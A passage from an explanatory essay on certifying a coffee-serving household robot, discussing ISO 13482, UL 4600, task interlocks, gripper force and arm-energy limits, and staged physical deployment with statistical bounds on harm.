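ISO 13482 fits the coffee robot more closely, because its 2014 edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. An annex lists typical hazards, but manufacturers also have to identify the hazards of their own robot, including wrong autonomous decisions and sudden movements by people or pets.

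UL 4600 covers autonomous products, mainly vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case and lists many topics the case should address. It also calls for data from actual use that could show when an assumption in the case is wrong. A manufacturer could use a clean falsification result as evidence under any of these standards, but the result alone would not satisfy their provisions on unknown hazards.

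### Whether anything could still be certified

It is fair to object that requiring a complete list of household hazards would make certification impossible, since no such list is ever complete. People buy ovens and ladders without one, and a robot that nobody may sell cannot help a person with a disability carry a drink. But engineers can also simplify the robot until a short list of hazards and a modest test cover most of what it can do.

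Restricting the tasks is the most direct way. Jang and colleagues used their recorded runs to calculate the effect of an interlock that stops the robot whenever the instruction is empty. For the policy π0.5, the interlock would have prevented all 188 tasks completed in 200 runs without an instruction. It would still have let through 180 completed tasks after the instruction "do something" and 173 after "xxx". A panel with three buttons, each linked to an instruction that the engineers have tested, would block all of these instructions. But the owner could no longer ask for anything else, which is a real loss for a robot whose main attraction is that it accepts any instruction.

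Physical limits can reduce harm that nobody listed. If the paper cup collapses at 20 newtons and the gripper's motor cannot exceed 18, the robot cannot crush the cup in its grip, even if no formula mentions crushing. If the moving parts of the arm have an effective mass of 3 kilograms and cannot exceed half a metre per second, they carry at most 0.375 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a 300-gram mug that falls 13 centimetres. A weak, slow arm can still knock over a candle. Sinha and colleagues add that soft materials reduce the consequences of control failures, but that a robot's hardware also restricts which hazards it can detect, so a robot without a sense of smell may serve spoiled milk.

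Staged deployment tests the physical robot, so the results do not depend on the simulator's physics, and observers can return an hour later to look for a cup near the edge of the table. If 300 deliveries in conditions like normal use cause no harm that observers can see, the same calculation bounds the rate of such harm at 1%, at 95% confidence. But if the true rate were 1%, those deliveries would have a 95% chance of causing harm at least once. The early deliveries should therefore use lukewarm water, with nobody within reach, and the observers should record every spill as if the liquid had been hot.

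Sinha and colleagues recommend combining many imperfect simulated tests with a limited number of physical ones, and continuing to evaluate robots after release. They also want measures of safety to separate failures by severity. This would improve the claim about the coffee robot, because a stain on the tablecloth and a scalded hand count equally toward the 1.1%.

A certificate for the restricted robot could allow version 2.3, with the 18-newton gripper, to carry lidded drinks below 50 °C from the counter to the table while an adult is at home. The certificate would lapse with the next policy update.
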